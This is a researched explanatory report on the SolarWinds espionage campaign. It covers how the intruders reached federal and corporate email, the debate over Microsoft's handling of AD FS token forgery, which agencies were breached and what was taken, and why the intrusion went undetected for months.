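The intruders first had to get from the Orion server to the sign-on server, which normally meant obtaining an administrator's login, perhaps one stored on the Orion server. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said the intruders entered his company's network through Orion and immediately went for keys and tokens. Once they had valid credentials and a way past two-factor authentication, they moved on to FireEye's Office 365 accounts. Mandia said the only sign of such an intrusion might be somebody logging in as an employee, which was even harder to spot during the pandemic, when everyone was logging in from home.

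Although the intruders had access to every mailbox, Mandia said they targeted particular people and searched for keywords, as if they had a list of things to collect. He compared them to a hotel thief who could have taken the master key but instead got a separate key for each room he wanted. Targeting mailboxes this way took more work than grabbing everything, but it fits the caution they had shown in choosing victims.

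The Treasury Department is the best-known case in which the intruders apparently stole such a key. The department briefed Senator Ron Wyden's staff in December 2020, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement Following Treasury and IRS Briefing on SolarWinds Hack* dates the breach to July. Microsoft told Treasury that the intruders had compromised dozens of email accounts, including some in the department's most senior offices. According to Garcia's *Senator says hackers gained access to dozens of email accounts*, a Wyden aide told Reuters that the intruders had taken control of a cryptographic key that let employees use several services with one username and password.

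That describes single sign-on, so the key was very probably the one that signs tokens. Such a key doesn't decrypt anything. The intruders could read Treasury's email because the email service treated them as the owners of the mailboxes. Wyden's own statement is less clear. He said the breach "seems to involve" the theft of encryption keys, and used this to argue against giving governments special access to encrypted messages.

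### Other ways to reach the mail

Microsoft says the intruders usually got in without forged tokens, though these drew the most attention. In *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, its president, Brad Smith (2021), testified that Microsoft had notified 60 customers whose data the intruders had probably accessed. The intruders had used forged tokens against 15% of them, or about nine. In the other 85% of cases, they obtained Office 365 credentials in other ways, typically by stealing an IT administrator's password. Smith said this was easy in some networks because staff had left credentials exposed.

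The 15% figure covers only what Microsoft could see, which was traffic between its customers and Office 365, not the customers' internal networks or other companies' clouds. The figure also doesn't measure what the intruders took from each customer, and Treasury was apparently among the nine or so customers in that 15%.

Another method was to misuse cloud permissions. Organisations often let programs read their mail automatically, for example to archive it or scan it for viruses. Each program has its own cloud identity and credentials. An intruder with enough privileges can add a second set of credentials and then read mail as the program, without logging in as any employee. CISA (2021) reported that the intruders had used compromised applications and additional credentials in this way to reach cloud data at government and private organisations. The NSA warned that intruders with enough privileges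 could also set up their own fake sign-on system, without needing to steal the real one's key.

All of these methods require the intruder to get an identity that the cloud service already accepts, so replacing a stolen signing key would have been only part of the clean-up. An agency also had to look for extra credentials on programs it had approved years earlier and perhaps forgotten.

### Should Microsoft have warned its customers?

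Microsoft faced questions about the forged tokens because it makes Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a widely used sign-on server. The dispute is over whether the method exploits a flaw in AD FS, and whether Microsoft should have warned customers about it regardless.

Microsoft maintained in 2021 that there was no flaw. In written answers published in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questions for the Record* (2021), Smith said the tokens "worked as intended", because the intruders could already act as network administrators when they made the tokens. Intruders with that much control have many other options, as the 85% showed, so Microsoft had focused on keeping them from gaining it. Smith added that the company had learned of the technique from CyberArk's article in 2017, at the same time as everyone else, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used it in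 a real attack before this campaign.

In June 2024 ProPublica published a different history. Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist, had begun investigating a break-in at an American technology company in 2016. After months of research he concluded that an intruder could steal the key from AD FS and impersonate users in the cloud, leaving little trace. He reported this before CyberArk's article appeared. Microsoft's security response centre declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into a server on the customer's premises. It held that this break-in crossed the "security boundary" and that the later move to the cloud did not.

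Harris then proposed a temporary measure: telling customers to turn off the feature that carried a single login through to the cloud. By his account, product managers agreed that the problem was serious but objected that a public warning would tip off attackers, and that turning the feature off would stop federal employees from using their smart cards to reach cloud services. He says one manager also worried about losing a huge Pentagon contract and called the refusal a business decision. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020, four months before the SolarWinds disclosure. ProPublica reports that after the disclosure, Microsoft advised customers to turn the feature off.

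Harris's former supervisor confirmed referring him to the response centre, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned the force about AD FS. Harris also posted a guarded warning on LinkedIn in 2019, and Microsoft did not dispute the findings. The managers' motives are less certain, because only Harris has described them. Three colleagues remember him complaining about the decision at the time, but their memories aren't independent evidence of what the managers said. Harris also now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had the same commercial interest when he blamed "architectural limitations" in AD FS at the 2021 hearing.

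Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Some evidence supports this. A CyberArk researcher recalled that when his firm described the method to a group of security experts, many asked what the big deal was. The NSA said that these techniques alone do not amount to vulnerabilities in the design of single sign-on. At a House hearing on the day ProPublica's article came out, Smith said he hadn't had a chance to read it, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Shortfalls*.

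At least one person at Microsoft evidently understood the danger by 2015, before CyberArk had named the method. In his written questions, Wyden quotes a senior Microsoft employee who wrote that year that anyone who got hold of the signing certificate could "easily impersonate" the server. Together with Harris's account, this makes it harder to defend the claim that Microsoft first learned of the danger in 2017.

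It is less clear whether anyone had used the method before. Vumetric's *NSA warns of hackers forging cloud authentication information* (2020) dates the use of such techniques to at least 2017, which conflicts with Smith's answer. But CyberArk published its article on the method that year, so the date may refer to that publication rather than to an attack.

The security-boundary argument is right that an intruder must already control the sign-on server, or something close to it, to forge tokens, and that such an intruder can do plenty of damage without them. But forged tokens extend the intruder's reach from machines in the customer's building to the customer's cloud services, where the intruder can impersonate anyone, get past the second factor and stay after a round of password changes. Microsoft was also telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data. Customers using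 AD FS had good reason to want to know that, for them, the cloud was only as safe as a server in their own building.

So Microsoft probably should have given a clearer warning, even if AD FS had no flaw in the narrow sense. But a warning probably would not have stopped the SVR. Customers could already have acted on CyberArk's article, which had been public for three years. Doing so would have blocked only one of the intruders' methods, which they used against about one in seven of the victims Microsoft identified. At Treasury, though, a better-guarded key might have made a difference. Special hardware can keep such a key from being copied, as a later section explains.

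### Victims with no link to Orion

The intruders also had several initial ways into a network. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told the Wall Street Journal in January 2021 that about 30% of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). A CISA spokesperson gave SecurityWeek no percentage but said that "significant numbers" of both government and private victims were in this group.

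Wales's wording was a little looser than that of the headlines, which often said that 30% of victims did not use SolarWinds software. The intruders could have used a supplier's Orion server to reach a company that had none of its own. Kurtz told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that email stolen from one organisation could lead intruders to the next.

The percentage fits the victim counts fairly well. If it applied to the government's later total of nine agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 33 victims would have had no direct link to SolarWinds and about 76 would have had one. That is consistent with SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100. This check is rough because Wales spoke several weeks before the government published its total.

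The intruders can't have entered some victims' networks through Orion. In *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, Wales (2021) told a Senate committee about related break-ins to Office 365 accounts that happened before SolarWinds shipped the backdoor. Investigators did not know how the intruders had entered those networks.

When investigators had a lead, it often involved a password. Mandia said the most common alternative his firm saw was password spraying, which means guessing common passwords across many accounts. Smith gave the example of trying a local football slogan on a thousand addresses around Green Bay, Wisconsin. Mandia also described a more targeted version, in which the intruders try passwords leaked from one website on the same people's work accounts. CISA was also looking into administrator credentials that victims had left unsecured, according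 to Redmondmag's *CISA Points to APT Attack Methods Besides 'Solorigate'* (2021).

Smith wrote that the intruders appeared to have used other supply-chain attacks as well, and cited Mimecast, an email-security company that said hackers had abused one of its certificates to reach Microsoft accounts. At the hearing he said that 82% of the 60 customers were outside government, and suggested that the intruders had targeted some of them as a way into agencies. An agency with good security may have given a password to a computer service provider, an accounting firm or a think tank with worse security. Smith was guessing at the motive, and he named no agency reached this way. In all, Microsoft thought the intruders might have used up to a dozen means of entry in a year.

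Wales therefore said the operation "should not be thought of as the SolarWinds campaign", according to Gizmodo's *30% of 'SolarWinds' Hacking Victims Did Not Actually Use SolarWinds Software*. SolarWinds' chief executive also disliked the name. Smith preferred to call it "at its core" an identity attack, though that description suited Microsoft less well because the company sells identity systems.

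The SVR entered most of the known victims' networks through SolarWinds' Orion software, which gave it a wider choice of targets than password guessing could have. To get from there to email, the intruders needed control of the victims' identity systems. The name "SolarWinds intrusion" describes only how they entered, so an agency that took it literally might have removed Orion and considered the matter closed while the intruders kept reading its email with a stolen key.

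## Which agencies were breached, and what was taken?

Based on public accounts, the intruders mostly took email. They read the email of federal prosecutors in much of the country and, reportedly, of the acting secretary of homeland security. The agencies have said little about their losses, so much of the account below comes from members of Congress or anonymous officials, and some of it conflicts.

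### Who were the nine?

At a White House briefing in February 2021, Neuberger said that nine agencies had been compromised but did not name them. When a reporter asked what data they had lost, she answered that it "varies agency by agency" and that there was certainly an impact on national security.

Installing the bad update was apparently not enough for an agency to count as compromised. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, notes that her figure matched an earlier official estimate that the intruders had carried out "follow-on" activity at fewer than ten agencies.

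Federal agencies must tell Congress about any "major incident". OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report to Congress*, published by the White House budget office in September 2022, names five agencies that declared one over Orion: Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice, Treasury and NASA. This is close to an official list of the agencies breached, but it omits a sixth, the Department of Energy, which confirmed in December 2020 that it had found the malware on its networks.

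Press reports add the State Department, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Institutes of Health, which brings the total to nine, though perhaps by coincidence. The evidence for these three is much thinner, and reporters also named parts of the Pentagon. OMB's report covers only the executive branch, so it would omit the federal courts whether or not the intruders had reached them.

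VOA carried a report that a suspected Chinese group had used a separate flaw in SolarWinds software to get into part of the US government. That breach doesn't belong in the count of agencies affected by this intrusion.

### Treasury

Most of what is public about the Treasury breach comes from Senator Wyden, whose staff the department briefed in December 2020. From July of that year, the intruders used the stolen sign-on key to open dozens of mailboxes. They also broke into systems in the Departmental Offices, where Treasury's highest-ranking officials work. According to Wyden's Senate Finance Committee statement, Treasury still did not know everything the intruders had done or precisely what they had stolen. The tax service, the IRS, told his staff that it had no evidence of a compromise.

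On the day of the briefing, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin gave a much more positive account on CNBC. Nextgov quotes him as saying that "there's been no damage" and that the department had not seen "any large amounts of information displaced".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mnuchin may have meant that the intruders had not destroyed anything, though nobody had claimed they had, and his remark about information covered only what the department had seen. But he offered this as reassurance, adding that "we are completely on top of this", while his own staff were telling the Senate that they didn't know what had been taken.

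Treasury later declared a major incident, which also favours Wyden's account. According to GAO, OMB's definition of a major incident broadly requires that it be likely to cause demonstrable harm, for example to national security, foreign relations or the economy.

### Homeland Security

Suderman (2021), in *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails*, reported for the Associated Press that the intruders gained access to the email of Chad Wolf, acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and of staff whose jobs included hunting threats from foreign countries. DHS includes CISA, so the intruders may have been reading the email of people responsible for detecting them. Suderman interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials, none of whom he named.

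A day later, ABC News reported a larger number of breached accounts. Three unnamed sources said authorities believed the intruders had breached the accounts of Wolf and dozens of other DHS officials (Levine and Barr, 2021, *SolarWinds cyberhack gained access to then-acting DHS chief's emails*). A former official also told ABC News that the intruders might have compromised the mail of CISA's leaders.

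DHS acknowledged only that the intruders had targeted "a small number" of employees' accounts, which in a department that large could mean a few dozen. It did not deny the reports about Wolf. Representative Pat Fallon had also indicated at a hearing that hackers had got into a DHS secretary's email. Wolf would say only that he had several accounts as secretary, so it is unclear whether the intruders reached the one he used for important business.

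Suderman reports that in the days after the discovery, Wolf and other senior officials switched to wiped phones and the encrypted messaging app Signal. They evidently no longer trusted their usual channels.

Nobody has said publicly what the intruders learned from these mailboxes. But the threat hunters' mail could have shown the SVR which of its methods the Americans already recognised. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who was by then advising SolarWinds, described this as a natural aim for any intruder: "I want to know what they know about me".

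### Energy and the nuclear weapons agency

The most alarming headlines concerned the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. On 17 December 2020 Politico reported that the department and NNSA had evidence of hackers in their networks. The story, Bertrand (2020), in *Nuclear weapons agency breached amid massive cyber onslaught*, relied on unnamed officials, who said they had found suspicious activity in five places:

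- the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent regulator that holds sensitive data on the electricity grid
- the Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories, which do research on nuclear weapons and civil nuclear power
- the Office of Secure Transportation, which moves enriched uranium and other materials for the stockpile
- the Richland Field Office, which oversees the clean-up of a disused plutonium site in Washington state.

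According to GAO, CISA distinguished networks where the backdoor had at most contacted its operators from those where the intruders had gone further. Bertrand's officials did not say which group the networks with "suspicious activity" belonged to. They said the hackers had done more damage at FERC than elsewhere but did not explain how, and they admitted that the department did not yet know whether the attackers had been able to access anything.

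FERC commissioner Neil Chatterjee said there was no "conclusive evidence" that the hackers had accessed the agency's systems or removed data, Vasquez and Sobczak (2020) reported the next day in *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*. The Washington Examiner, by contrast, quotes Politico as reporting evidence of "highly malicious activity" at FERC. Both accounts could be true, since investigators could have found worrying traces that did not yet prove anything. Chatterjee spoke on the record, but only four days after the operation became public, and neither account included details that an outsider could check.

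An intruder at FERC could have copied data showing where an attack on the grid would do the most harm. That is a more realistic worry than Bertrand's suggestion that the breach might have been an effort to disrupt the grid, because FERC does not control power flows and GAO later described the whole operation as espionage.

### What "business networks only" means

Department of Energy spokeswoman Shaylyn Hynes said in the department's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that the malware had been "isolated to business networks only" and had not affected the department's "mission essential national security functions", including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Hynes confirmed to reporters that the affected business networks included NNSA's, according to The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*.

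She did not define the term. A business network usually carries an organisation's email, calendars, contracts and payroll. NNSA's mission networks would presumably be those used to design weapons and manage the stockpile. If the two are properly separated, an intruder who controls the business network still has no route to the mission networks.

But Hynes's statement was about where the department had found malware, and the intruders did not always need malware. FireEye observed that they routinely removed their backdoors once they had working passwords. Finding malware only on office machines therefore doesn't prove that the intruders went nowhere else.

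Her assurance about "functions" also doesn't rule out theft, because a laboratory can work normally while somebody copies its documents, as is usual in espionage. She was describing an investigation that was a few days old, and she qualified her statement with "at this point". Bertrand's officials expected it might take weeks to learn the full extent of the damage.

Business networks can hold information that a foreign intelligence service would want. One former senior official told Suderman that the hackers had obtained the private schedules of Energy Department officials, including the secretary, Dan Brouillette. His schedule could show whom he was meeting and when he would be travelling.

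Nuclear secrets were probably safe, mainly because weapons designs are classified and governments normally keep classified files on networks with no connection to the internet. Hynes did not mention this. SUNBURST needed an internet connection to receive orders, so a copy on a classified network should have been useless to its operators. Bryson Bort, founder of the security company Scythe, told Vasquez and Sobczak that a jump to classified networks was "highly unlikely", though he was not part of the investigation. In *U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians*, Turton, Riley and Jacobs (2020) report that a single unnamed source told Bloomberg the hack had affected unclassified systems.

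### Justice

The Justice Department published more about its losses than any other agency discussed here. It announced on 6 January 2021 that it had discovered intruders in its Office 365 email on 24 December, and that they may have accessed around 3% of its mailboxes (Department of Justice, 2021).

The compromised accounts were spread very unevenly across the Department of Justice. In July 2021 the department named 27 US Attorneys' offices, the regional offices that prosecute federal crimes, where the intruders had compromised at least one account. In the four offices that cover New York state, they had accessed the accounts of at least 80% of employees. The department did not explain why the share was so much higher in New York.

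The department believes that the intruders had access from about 7 May to 27 December 2020. The start date fits Microsoft's estimate that hands-on work began in May. By the department's account, the intruders still had access two weeks after the operation became public and three days after the department noticed them in its email.

All the messages and attachments in those accounts during that period were exposed, and the department said it was responding as if the intruders had access to everything. This was sensible, because a prosecutor's mailbox may contain the names of witnesses, drafts of charges and arguments about whether a case is strong enough to bring, all of which can be valuable even if they aren't classified.

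The department has since changed the wording of its statement. Windows Central's *U.S. attorneys' offices' Microsoft 365 accounts fell victim to SolarWinds attack* quotes the original as blaming the group "responsible for the SolarWinds breach". The current page, updated in October 2022, refers to the group responsible for the breach of the department's email. The department gives no reason for the change, and the new wording alone is not evidence of a new finding about how the intruders got in.

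### The less documented breaches

For the remaining agencies there is little to report beyond the fact of a breach, and for some of them even that is uncertain.

The evidence of a breach is firmest for Commerce and NASA, because both declared major incidents. Reuters reported on the first day that the hackers were monitoring email at Commerce's internet and telecommunications agency. OMB does not say how many accounts were affected at Commerce or describe what NASA lost. Commerce declared another major incident in the same fiscal year, over a flaw in a remote-access product called Pulse Connect Secure, so a report of hackers at Commerce in that period may not concern the SVR's operation.

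A person familiar with the matter told Turton and colleagues that the hackers had breached the State Department. The department did not declare a major incident, and none of the accounts describes what the hackers took.

The FAA, which regulates civil aviation, told the Associated Press in February 2021 that the hack had not affected it, but said a few days later that it was still investigating. A former administration official then confirmed to the AP that the agency was among the victims. The official said the agency had struggled for weeks to work out how many of its servers ran SolarWinds software, so its initial denial looks premature.

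The evidence is weaker still for the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. OODA Loop, a trade site, lists it among the breached agencies without giving a source.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon was breached. The Hill's list of victims includes branches of the Pentagon, but the Defense Department did not declare a major incident. It was also exempt from sending CISA the reports on the intrusion that were required of civilian agencies.

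### What the intruders were looking for

The best account of what the SVR learned from this mail is Menn and Bing's October 2021 Reuters report, *Hackers in SolarWinds breach stole data on US sanctions policy, intelligence probes*. People involved in the investigation told Reuters that the hackers took information on counter-intelligence investigations, policy on sanctioning Russians and the American response to COVID-19. One of them considered the exposure of counter-intelligence work against Russia the worst of the losses.

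These people spoke anonymously, but Microsoft reached a similar conclusion in a report published that week. It said the spies were ultimately after government material on sanctions and other Russia-related policy, and on American methods for catching Russian hackers. Microsoft inferred this from the kinds of customers and accounts the spies targeted, which doesn't show whether they found the material. Some government investigators had more direct evidence. They told Menn and Bing that they could see the terms the intruders had typed when searching American files, including "sanctions". This fits Mandia's description of intruders who searched mail for keywords.

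Such information is useful even if it is never stored on a classified network. For instance, if the Russian government learned which companies and officials the United States planned to sanction, it could warn them to move their money first.

Menn and Bing do not say what the hackers took from each agency. The plans about sanctions may well have come from Treasury and the counter-intelligence cases from Justice, but that is a guess based on what the two departments do.

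### Did anyone confirm that classified systems were safe?

Two departments said they had so far found no sign of a breach of their classified systems. In January 2021, less than two weeks after discovering the intruders in its email, the Justice Department said "we have no indication that any classified systems were impacted". Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had told CNBC in December that his department had at that point seen no break-in to its classified systems, only access to unclassified ones. The same day, his staff told the Senate that they did not know everything the intruders had done.

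Other officials were less direct about classified systems. Hynes's statement for Energy referred to mission functions and business networks but did not use the word "classified". Neuberger did not address classified systems at the February White House briefing either. She said that, judging by the intruders' techniques, the government thought they had probably accessed all the mail and documents on every network they had entered. When asked, she said the government had not ruled out that they had deleted or altered data.

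The belief that classified networks were not breached is therefore based mostly on what the intruders could reach, given how such networks are built, rather than on a government-wide search. The argument is good, and no public evidence contradicts it.

### What the agencies could not know

Many of the statements above report a lack of evidence: no evidence of a compromise at the IRS, no conclusive evidence at FERC, no indication at Justice. They are reassuring only to the extent that the agency would have found evidence if there had been any.

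Some agencies reported lacking the records to tell what was taken. CISA asked agencies whether they had kept enough telemetry to understand what the intruders might have done on their networks in the previous 180 days. GAO collected self-reported answers from 23 large civilian agencies. Eleven said they had enough, at least for their cloud systems. Six said they did not, one could not say, and five gave no answer or said the question did not apply, in many cases probably because they had never run an affected version of Orion.

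Even a full 180 days of records would not have covered the whole operation. On the day of the disclosure, they would have gone back only to mid-June 2020, more than a month after the intruders started reading the Justice Department's email.

Of the same 23 agencies, five told CISA they had seen anomalous activity, such as signs of stolen passwords or of an intruder moving between machines. Fourteen said they had not, and four gave no answer or said the question did not apply. GAO doesn't report how many of the fourteen were also among the six with too little telemetry, so some may have seen nothing because they had no way to detect it. The five are also fewer than the nine agencies the government counted as compromised. Some of the nine may lie outside GAO's 23, or the officials who filled in the forms may have missed what other investigators later found.

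How much an agency can learn from a search that finds no theft depends on its records. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50% chance that the intruders stole something. If its records would reveal nine thefts out of ten, and a search finds nothing, the chance of a theft falls to about 9%. If its records would reveal only one theft in ten, the same result barely lowers the chance, to about 47%. The agency could truthfully announce in either case that it has no evidence of theft.

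The count of major incidents also leaves out some breached agencies. Five of the 24 major agencies declared one. Of the other nineteen, two told GAO that nobody had compromised their information or systems, one had checked its systems for signs of the intruders and concluded that the incident did not qualify, and sixteen did not elaborate. Energy and, if the press reports are right, State were breached but did not declare a major incident.

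More than a year after the disclosure, GAO also warned in its report that the intruders might still have undiscovered access to some of the networks they had breached.

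## How long did it go unnoticed, and why?

By the time FireEye exposed the operation, the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for almost two years and in some customers' networks for most of 2020. At least three organisations had already noticed something wrong with an Orion server and investigated, but none of the three discovered that SolarWinds' own update was the cause.

### Four ways to count the time

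Dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and its discovery, depends in this case on whose network is meant. The table gives the dwell time from four possible starting dates to 13 December 2020, when the operation became public.

| Starting point | Time until disclosure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019: earliest trace of the intruders at SolarWinds | about 23 months | How long SolarWinds failed to notice them |
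| 4 September 2019: earliest suspicious activity in SolarWinds' first timeline | 466 days | How long SolarWinds had to catch the work on Orion, from the trial run onwards |
| 24 March 2020: date of SolarWinds' signature on the backdoored file | 264 days | The longest that a customer could have had that file |
| About 7 May 2020: intruders gain access to Justice Department email | 220 days | How long they could read one known victim's mail before the disclosure |

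The first figure is the right one for judging SolarWinds' security. Customers had less time to notice the intrusion, and because SUNBURST waited about two weeks before sending any traffic, none of them could have seen that traffic before April 2020. According to WIRED, the hackers had been in victims' networks for four to nine months by the time of the disclosure. The nine-month figure probably counts from when the backdoor arrived, since Microsoft thinks the hands-on work began only in May.

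Investigators have also reported a period longer than 23 months, at an American think tank where apparently the same intruders went undetected for several years.

### Three break-ins at one think tank

The think tank was a client of the security firm Volexity. Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) describes three incidents at the think tank in late 2019 and 2020. Volexity called the intruders Dark Halo and found no evidence of where they came from. CISA later judged their methods consistent with those of the SolarWinds operation.

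In the first incident, Volexity removed the intruders from the think tank's network after finding the tools and backdoors that had kept them there for years. The intruders returned through a flaw in the think tank's mail server. Volexity then saw them open a mailbox that required a second factor, although the system that handled the second factor had no record of a login attempt. They had stolen a secret key from the mail server and used it to calculate a value that the server accepted as proof that the user had already passed the second check, so they needed only the user's password.

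Volexity expelled the intruders again, but they returned in June and July 2020, this time through Orion. Volexity noticed suspicious administrative commands on the think tank's mail system and found that the intruders were exporting the mail of a few executives, policy experts and IT staff. They packed the mail into password-protected archives named as image files and put these in a folder of the think tank's webmail site, so that they could download them with an ordinary web request. Volexity doesn't explain the interest in IT staff, but their mail would have shown the intruders whether anyone had noticed them.

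Volexity concluded that the intruders had probably come in through the Orion server, but could not tell how they had taken control of it. The machines had restarted several times before Volexity arrived, which erased much of the evidence in their memory. The firm did not report the matter to SolarWinds. Its founder, Steven Adair, said in NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that "we thought we didn't have enough evidence to reach out" to the company or the government.

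Adair also told NPR that his team had thought the break-in might be related to "a bad update with SolarWinds". If so, Volexity had guessed the right answer five months before FireEye proved it. But in its own report, published the day after the disclosure, Volexity said only that it had considered an unknown flaw or some other means of access. That earlier, vaguer account is probably closer to what Volexity believed in July, because the update was public knowledge by the time Adair spoke to NPR.

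Volexity also had a clue that the operation extended beyond one think tank. The intruders had mistakenly left their control servers open to web requests from anyone, and the servers' replies had an unusual format. Volexity searched for that format in July 2020 and found nine internet addresses. The intruders often used separate servers for each victim, so some of the nine may well have been used in other break-ins. Volexity's report doesn't mention passing the addresses to anyone before December, and the intruders later corrected their mistake.

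### The Justice Department's trial copy of Orion

The Justice Department had come across the operation even earlier. In late May 2020 it noticed that one of its servers, which was running a trial version of Orion, was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. This became public only in 2023, when WIRED reported it, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The department asked Mandiant, FireEye's investigations business, to find out whether someone had hacked the server, and also brought in Microsoft. According to the account quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023), the investigators suspected that hackers had broken into this one server, possibly through a flaw in Orion. They asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers could not find a flaw. The two sides stopped communicating in July without solving the mystery, and a month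 later the department bought Orion.

SolarWinds had disclosed part of this episode in January 2021 without naming the customer. It said it had investigated suspicious activity reported by a customer, working with the customer and two outside security companies, and had found neither the cause nor the malicious code. Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024) says two organisations reported suspicious activity to SolarWinds in 2020, one of them the US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases. These accounts are consistent, which makes the anonymous one easier to believe.

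The engineers' failure is understandable, because they were looking for a mistake that an outsider could exploit, and the attackers had deliberately added malicious code to Orion. If the engineers searched the stored source code, as programmers normally would, they were reading a clean copy. To find SUNBURST, they would have had to decompile the file SolarWinds shipped or compare it with a fresh build from a trusted machine, and they had little reason to suspect their own build server.

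The intruders had access to some SolarWinds employees' email and may have used it to follow the inquiry. They removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, soon after the Justice Department became suspicious, perhaps because they had read that a customer was asking about Orion and wanted to leave before someone found SUNSPOT. This is only a guess from the timing. Microsoft's explanation, that the intruders already had enough targets, would account for the removal equally well.

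The Justice Department called in two security companies and the vendor, so Schneier on Security, the blog of the security writer Bruce Schneier, is too harsh in saying that the department "ignored" what it had detected. But the department was slow to tell the public. When it announced in January 2021 that intruders had been in its email, it dated the discovery to 24 December. According to the WIRED passage in Slashdot's *The DOJ Detected the SolarWinds Hack 6 Months Earlier Than First Disclosed*, neither the department nor CISA revealed the earlier finding.

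The department estimated that the intruders had been able to read staff email for about three weeks when it noticed the odd traffic, and that the missed diagnosis let them keep that access for another seven months.

### An alert at Palo Alto Networks

In the autumn, the security company Palo Alto Networks detected an attempt to download Cobalt Strike, the testing tool that the intruders used for their second stage, on one of its Orion servers. The company's own security product blocked the download, and its staff disconnected the server from the rest of the network and investigated. Four days after the disclosure, Palo Alto Networks (2020) wrote that it had "thought this was an isolated incident".

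The date of the Palo Alto Networks incident is uncertain. The company says only that it happened "recently". NPR puts it three months after Volexity's July discovery, which would be October, while SolarWinds dates the second of its two customer incidents to November. NPR also reports that SolarWinds and Palo Alto Networks worked on the problem together for three months. That can't be right if they began in October, because the backdoor was public by mid-December.

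The accounts also differ on what Palo Alto Networks found. NPR reports that it discovered a malicious backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. The company itself describes only a blocked download, in a post that also advertises the product that blocked it. The company's version fits the outcome better, because anyone who had isolated the backdoor would have been close to uncovering the supply-chain attack. SolarWinds' chief executive told NPR that neither company could identify a supply-chain attack, and that "the ticket got closed as a result".

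Palo Alto Networks added the technical traces of the attack to its products so that they would detect the same traces at its customers. This probably helped very little, because these intruders, unlike most, left different traces at each victim.

### Why nobody joined the pieces

By the end of November, several organisations had separate clues. Volexity knew of a suspicious Orion server and had a list of control addresses. The Justice Department, Mandiant and Microsoft knew of another Orion server with unexplained traffic. Palo Alto Networks knew of a third, on which someone had tried to install an attack tool. Any one of these could have been an ordinary break-in at a single organisation, but three within about half a year, all centred on the same product, would have been much harder to explain that way.

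At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022), Brad Smith of Microsoft said that information about attacks "too often exists in silos", both in government and in companies. Kevin Mandia of FireEye told the House of Representatives that victims keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, 2021). Those fears may explain some of the silence, but they fit these three cases poorly. Two of the organisations did contact SolarWinds, and the third, Volexity, says it held back because it had too little to report.

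Sharing more information might not have been enough, either. SolarWinds knew about both the Justice Department's case and Palo Alto Networks' case before December but did not find the backdoor. The two reports came months apart and described different symptoms, and a company with 33,000 Orion customers presumably receives many reports that lead nowhere.

July was probably the best opportunity to discover the intrusion sooner. SolarWinds was ending its exchange with the Justice Department without an answer, just as Volexity was deciding that it had too little evidence to call SolarWinds. A call would have given SolarWinds a second, independent case within weeks of the first, from a firm that had studied the intruders for months. It might have persuaded the engineers that the problem lay in the product, though they would still have had to look in the right file to find it.

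### Why the security tools missed it

Most of the roughly 100 organisations the intruders targeted seem to have noticed nothing. Mandia told the House that the victims learned of the breach only when the police or a business partner, such as FireEye or Microsoft, informed them.

Much security software looks for files, addresses or patterns of behaviour that analysts have already identified as malicious. This catches many attacks, because most attackers reuse their tools, but it can't catch something that nobody has seen before. SUNBURST was new, and it arrived in a signed update to a trusted program. The tools that came after it were nearly as hard to recognise. According to Volexity, very few of the intruders' files had reached VirusTotal after a year of activity. VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to check.

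The Department of Homeland Security runs a system called EINSTEIN to detect intrusions into civilian agencies' networks. Chris Krebs, who headed CISA for most of the operation, told NPR that EINSTEIN catches only known threats and that this technique was "too novel" for it. He estimated that 90 to 95% of threats, including those from Russian intelligence, use known techniques. His role gave him a reason to favor this explanation, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence. Nobody had published SUNBURST's control domain or its fingerprint before 13 December, so EINSTEIN had nothing to compare the traffic with.

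NPR adds that EINSTEIN does not scan software updates. Scanning them would have made little difference here, because a scanner that recognised only known malicious code would have let this update through.

American intelligence agencies were no better placed to detect the intrusion. The National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command watch foreign networks for signs of a coming attack, but the intruders operated from inside the United States on servers rented from Amazon and GoDaddy. They also favoured lapsed domains with long histories, which got past tools that treat newly registered domains as suspicious.

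The intruders gave defenders little to observe. Mandia told senators that the intruders would spend about three hours on FireEye's systems one day and then stay away for a week, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. At the think tank, they usually came about once a week to collect mail, and deleted the records of their export requests afterwards.

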